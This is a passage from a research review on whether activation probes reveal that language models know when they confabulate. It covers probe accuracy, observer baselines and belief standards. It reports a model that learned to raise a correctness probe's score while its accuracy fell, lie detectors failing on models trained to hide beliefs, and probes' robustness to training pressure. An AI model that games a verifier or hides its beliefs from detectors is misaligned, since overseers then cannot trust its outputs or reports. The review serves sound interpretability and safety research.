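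Goodfire suggests that a model might not use such information because it treats the task as something closer to fiction, because earlier training rewarded confident answers, or because the parts of the network that check facts are poorly connected to those that write. Another possible reason, suggested by Kumaran and colleagues' results, is that a model evaluates an answer most fully just after writing it. The evaluation would then come too late to change the answer, unless a prompt to reconsider gave the model a chance to use it.

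### Whether the probes stayed accurate

Training a model on a probe's score can make the probe useless in two ways. The model's activations may change until the probe no longer works on them, or the model may learn to write text that scores well without being correct. Computing the score from a frozen copy of the model removes the incentive for the first, because the trained model's own activations never enter the reward, but it doesn't prevent the second. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) rewarded a small arithmetic model only for the score of a correctness probe with an AUROC of 0.98. That score rose to 0.99 while the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

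Prasad and colleagues saw no such collapse. According to Gemini's grades, the model's corrections and retractions became more successful during training, with most of the improvement by step 300. The rewards for legibility and relevance may have helped, as may having the probes score short passages about a specific claim. The researchers acknowledge that the model might still learn to exploit the probes with longer training.

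They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 passages, once with activations from the original model and once with activations from the trained one. The success rates were almost the same. This is good evidence that the probes still ranked passages well, but it comes from a single training run and doesn't show whether the probes' probabilities stayed calibrated.

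The researchers' tests can't show whether training the model made the probe that detects hallucinated claims less accurate, because the tests before and after training used different measures and different claims. Before training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out. After training, the researchers tested it on claims that the other probe had located, in text with corrections inserted. In that test, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56% of all the hallucinations. The reward never included this probe's score, so the model had no direct incentive to evade it. A model rewarded for not being flagged by this probe might behave quite differently.

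## When an accurate probe is evidence of internal knowledge

The conclusion that a model knows when it is making things up combines the four claims in this table. A high probe score, such as an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting confabulation, directly supports only the claim in the top row.

| Claim | What it needs beyond accuracy | What could be true instead |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can decode the information | Scores on new examples that beat a probe trained on shuffled labels | The probe fitted noise |
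| The information concerns the model's own state | Better scores than the text alone or another model's activations give | The probe detects hard questions or implausible answers |
| The model uses the information | Pushes along the direction change behaviour, and equal pushes in random directions do not | Later layers ignore the information |
| The model knows it | A signal that stays consistent across wordings and subjects and guides the output as a belief would | Several unrelated signals agree with the truth on the test set |

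The claims are largely independent. For example, a model could rely heavily on a signal unrelated to its own state, such as whether a passage is about medicine.

Decodability is the easiest claim to establish. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals. On Llama-3.1-8B's activations, every probe had an AUROC of 1.0. On the same network with random weights, the AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58, so the probes depended on something the model had learned in training. Testing whether a model uses what a probe decodes requires interventions such as steering, which have given mixed results. The other two claims need different kinds of evidence.

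### Probes on a model that only reads the text

If a probe detects a model's own state, it should need that model's activations. Two studies instead took activations from an observer, a model that reads a text it did not write.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave Gemma 2 models a news article followed by a summary. One sentence of each summary came from a GPT-4.1 model instructed either to keep to the article or to invent a detail. The researchers used a logistic regression probe at the final full stop to predict which instruction the GPT-4.1 model had received. They also built ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning, for example when a bald man goes for a haircut.

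They report F1, which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are right. The probe scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries, 5 to 8 points above the best baseline, and lost little when they trained it on one set and tested it on the other. On ContraTales it scored 0.75, or 0.84 with the largest observer. If half of the endings are contradictory, flagging every one of them gives

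$$F_1 = \frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1} \approx 0.67$$

so 0.75 is a modest result.

The scores on news summaries may partly reflect novelty. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest scores consistently went to passages that repeated themselves. Steering a model away from hallucination along the same direction also made it repeat itself much more. An invented detail is new by definition, so a direction that runs from repetition to novelty would separate quite well the summaries that contain invented details from those that don't.

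Rathmayr and colleagues used the more natural errors in RAGTruth. They ran responses from six models through four other models, the observers, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. With the largest observer, the AUROC was 0.894 overall and ranged from 0.811 on GPT-4's responses to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

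Qwen2.5-14B did not write GPT-4's responses, so its activations cannot show whether GPT-4 had the relevant facts or was guessing. The probe must be detecting how Qwen2.5-14B processes the finished text and compares it with the supplied passage. Similarly, a proofreader can find errors in a manuscript without knowing how sure the author was. High accuracy on a model's own finished answers could come from the same kind of processing, without any awareness of having confabulated.

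The observers' activations just before the response gave AUROCs of only 0.522 to 0.524, which fits this explanation. But these values are oddly low. Hallucination rates in RAGTruth differ so much between tasks that knowing the task alone should give a higher AUROC. Perhaps the 5,000 responses in this comparison came mostly from one task.

Rathmayr and colleagues did not run a probe on the writers' own activations, so their study can't show how much extra information those contain.

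### Comparing a model's own activations with another's

The comparison with a second model's activations, suggested earlier as a stricter baseline, can isolate privileged information, meaning information available only from a model's own internals. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this comparison for predictions of whether a model would answer correctly. They trained linear probes at the last token of the question, once on the model's own activations and once on each of several other models'. Their measure is

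$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{best other}}$$

Over whole test sets, the gap was usually close to zero. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, and this overlap can hide privileged information. Suppose a probe on Gemma's activations predicts perfectly whether Gemma answers correctly. Its predictions will also be correct for Llama on about 80% of the questions, without any information from Llama, but wrong for Llama on every question that only one of the two models gets right.

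Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on those disagreements. A question's general difficulty is little help there, because it can't be used to predict which of the two models will succeed. The table gives the gaps, averaged over layers, for two sets of factual questions.

| Model whose success the probe predicts | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements |
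|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

Every gap on the disagreements was positive, and at the best layer the gaps for the three smaller models were 0.030 to 0.081. The advantage first appeared at about layer 10 to 15, so it may reflect whether the model has retrieved the fact. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any layer, and on one set of school problems, probes on the other models' activations usually did better.

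This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect something specific to the model, but the effect is small. The published figures imply that, averaged over layers, probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the disagreements. Part of the gap may come from the other model's activations leading probes to systematically wrong predictions, as in the Gemma example. That can happen only if those activations contain information about the other model's success, so some model-specific information must exist in either case.

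These probes read only the question. A similar test for confabulated answers would give the writer and an observer the same answers and use the same labels for both. Ideally, it would also compare right and wrong answers to the same question, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does, to rule out question difficulty as an explanation. The observer should know about as much as the writer. Otherwise, the writer's advantage might only show that the observer is worse at spotting false statements.

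### From a signal to a belief

An accurate probe may fail to report what a model believes even if its output depends entirely on the model's internal states. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give the example of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Training similarly rewards a probe for accurate output, regardless of whether or how the model itself uses the information.

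Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA 30b. The classifiers were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific statements but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Scores that far below 50% suggest that the "not" had little effect on the classifiers' output. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53% to 60%.

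Contrast-consistent search did no better, with 50% to 57% accuracy, although its loss was low. The probe had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, though only about half of each were true.

They expect such failures to continue because training statements need uncontroversial labels, and the truth of uncontroversial statements coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. Researchers can remove some of these coincidences, but to remove them all they would have to include statements that nobody can label with confidence.

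*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) responds to these problems with four requirements for calling an internal signal belief-like. A signal can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The signal should be right about statements on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Part of the reason for attributing beliefs at all is to explain why the model does well.
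- **Coherence.** It should give the same verdict on rewordings, opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and sensible verdicts on combinations with "and" and "or".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of decoding should work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently in every subject, but then a probe from one subject would be no help in another.
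- **Use.** The model should rely on the signal to decide what to write. For example, suppose a model has to recommend the cheaper of two record players, at $50 and $75. If an intervention makes it represent "75 is bigger than 50" as false, it should recommend the second one "because it is cheaper".

The earlier experiments show why no single requirement is enough. Azaria and Mitchell selected probes for accuracy, Burns and colleagues selected them for a form of coherence, and both methods failed on simple negations.

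The requirements concern beliefs about the world, but "the model knows it is guessing" attributes to the model a belief about itself. One way to extend the coherence requirement to such beliefs is to ask the model who directed a film, in several wordings, and then whether a particular person directed it. A signal that the model lacks the fact should be similar each time. If the signal changes with the wording, it is more likely a reaction to the prompt.

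### Replies and further doubts

Bao and colleagues argue that the failures on negation came from the models rather than the probes. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, the choice of probe made little difference. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which only requires a probe to beat chance and is a very low standard for showing that a model has a belief. Their result still suggests that coherence improves with capability, and that conclusions from 2023 may not hold for newer models.

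*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also provides evidence of approximate coherence. The probabilities from its probes were rarely exactly coherent, but they usually needed only modest adjustments to become so. The paper treats these probabilities as estimates of how strongly the activations support a statement, not as direct observations of a model's degrees of belief.

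A more basic objection, which Levinstein and Herrmann attribute to Shanahan, is that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Training a model to predict text could likewise lead it to track the truth, so they regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question.

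Even a representation of the truth may not be a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that imagining also represents the world, but that being untrue is a defect in a belief and not in an imagined scene. This distinction matters for language models because they often write in character. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises a related worry that representations may not count as beliefs if they don't guide behaviour consistently across prompts.

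*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight truth probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given under the same persona prompt. The failures could mean that the models have no truth signal that persists during role-play, or only that these probes had learned something other than truth.

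The most direct test uses models whose beliefs researchers have established by other means. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. These beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. When models were prompted to lie, activation probes had worked better on the more capable ones, but they did much worse on these 13. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

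### When the probe and the answer disagree

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, researchers sometimes take this as a sign that the model knows the truth and withholds it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two older models and three sets of questions. They compared each model's own answers, taken from its output probabilities, with those of a linear probe trained on correct and incorrect answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

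| Model | Source of the answer | BoolQ (yes or no) | SciQ (science) | CREAK (true or false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Output | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL | Probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J | Output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J | Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the model's output and the probe by how confident each was. They called a disagreement confabulation if the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure, and "deception" if both were confident and the probe was right. They put "deception" in quotation marks because they make no claim about intentions. They used "heterogeneity" for cases where the output and the probe did better on different questions.

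Confident contradictions between the probes and the model's outputs were rare except on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. In most disagreements, at least one of the two had low confidence. The probes' probabilities were much better calibrated than the model's output probabilities, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to this.

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without detecting any hidden knowledge. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 when the correct answer is yes and 0.6 when it is no. The model always answers yes, so it is right half the time on a balanced set. A probe that learns to put the threshold at 0.7 is right every time. But anyone with labelled examples could get the same accuracy by applying that threshold to the output probabilities, which already distinguish the two cases.

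Something like this may have happened on CREAK, where the outputs were barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and suspect that a better one would change the pattern. The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples and the model was given none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

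When Rathmayr and colleagues asked observer models directly whether a response contained unsupported content, the models' verdicts had AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, at least 0.166 below those of the probes on the same models. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that the activations carry information that the verdicts lack. But the comparison again favoured the probes, which had learned from thousands of labelled responses, while the verdicts came from a single untuned prompt.

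Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, make a stronger case for a difference between what activations encode and what the output shows. They gave four small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. Linear probes separated these prompts from the correct versions with AUROCs above 0.98, and they also detected a kind of error left out of training. Measures of output uncertainty did much worse, and none of the scores shown was higher than 0.70. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rate was about the same at both.

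"Knowing" overstates this result. The researchers had put the wrong number in the prompt, so the probe detected an error in supplied text, much as an observer would. The model's confidence in its next step is also separate from whether an earlier step was right. If the model calculates correctly from a wrong number, some confidence in that calculation is justified.

The same probes were near chance at predicting whether the model would give a wrong final answer, so they could be used to flag corrupted steps but not to identify which ones would lead to a wrong answer. But Goel and colleagues had trained the probes to detect corruption, and nearly all corrupted prompts scored high, which left little variation for ranking them. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers might do better.

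### Models that report their own probed states

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence so far doesn't show that models are introspecting when their descriptions of their internal states match a probe. They re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who trained a probe on sentences that did or didn't describe an ethical violation, and then labelled each sentence by its probe score. After seeing some labelled sentences in its prompt, the model could predict the labels of new ones.

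A high probe score mostly means that the sentence describes an ethical violation, which the model can infer from the sentence itself. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the ethical labels before training a new probe. This probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, but the direction no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text. The model's accuracy at predicting this probe's labels fell close to that of always guessing the more common label.

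The control shows that the original success doesn't require introspection, but it doesn't prove that models have no access to their activations. The shuffled probe's direction is arbitrary, and Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so even a linear classifier trained directly on the activations would struggle to find the direction from a limited number of examples.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a stored fact over a contradictory claim in the prompt. With three levels to choose from, Llama 3 70B was correct 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A linear classifier given only the input vectors for two names in the question, before any layer had processed them, was correct 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier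 relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

Self-reports of confabulation have the same weakness. If a question is about an obscure person, the unfamiliar name could both prompt a statement of uncertainty from the model and lower a recall probe's score. The statement and the score would then agree even if the statement did not depend on the state the probe detects.

Asking a second model to describe the activations does not avoid the problem. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested methods that feed one model's activations into another, which then answers questions about them. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the better method was 64% accurate on average at naming facts such as a country's currency. The same model was also 64% accurate when it was given only the original text. In further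 tests, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than the other model's.

Singh and colleagues add that even a report based on information missing from the input would not be enough to show introspection in the strong sense. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review also relies on its activations, and nobody calls that introspection. They think strong introspection requires a second process that takes the model's first computation as its input. This process should be able to fail separately, for example by attaching the wrong confidence to a correct answer. They argue that finding it would take evidence about the model's internal mechanisms as well as its reports.
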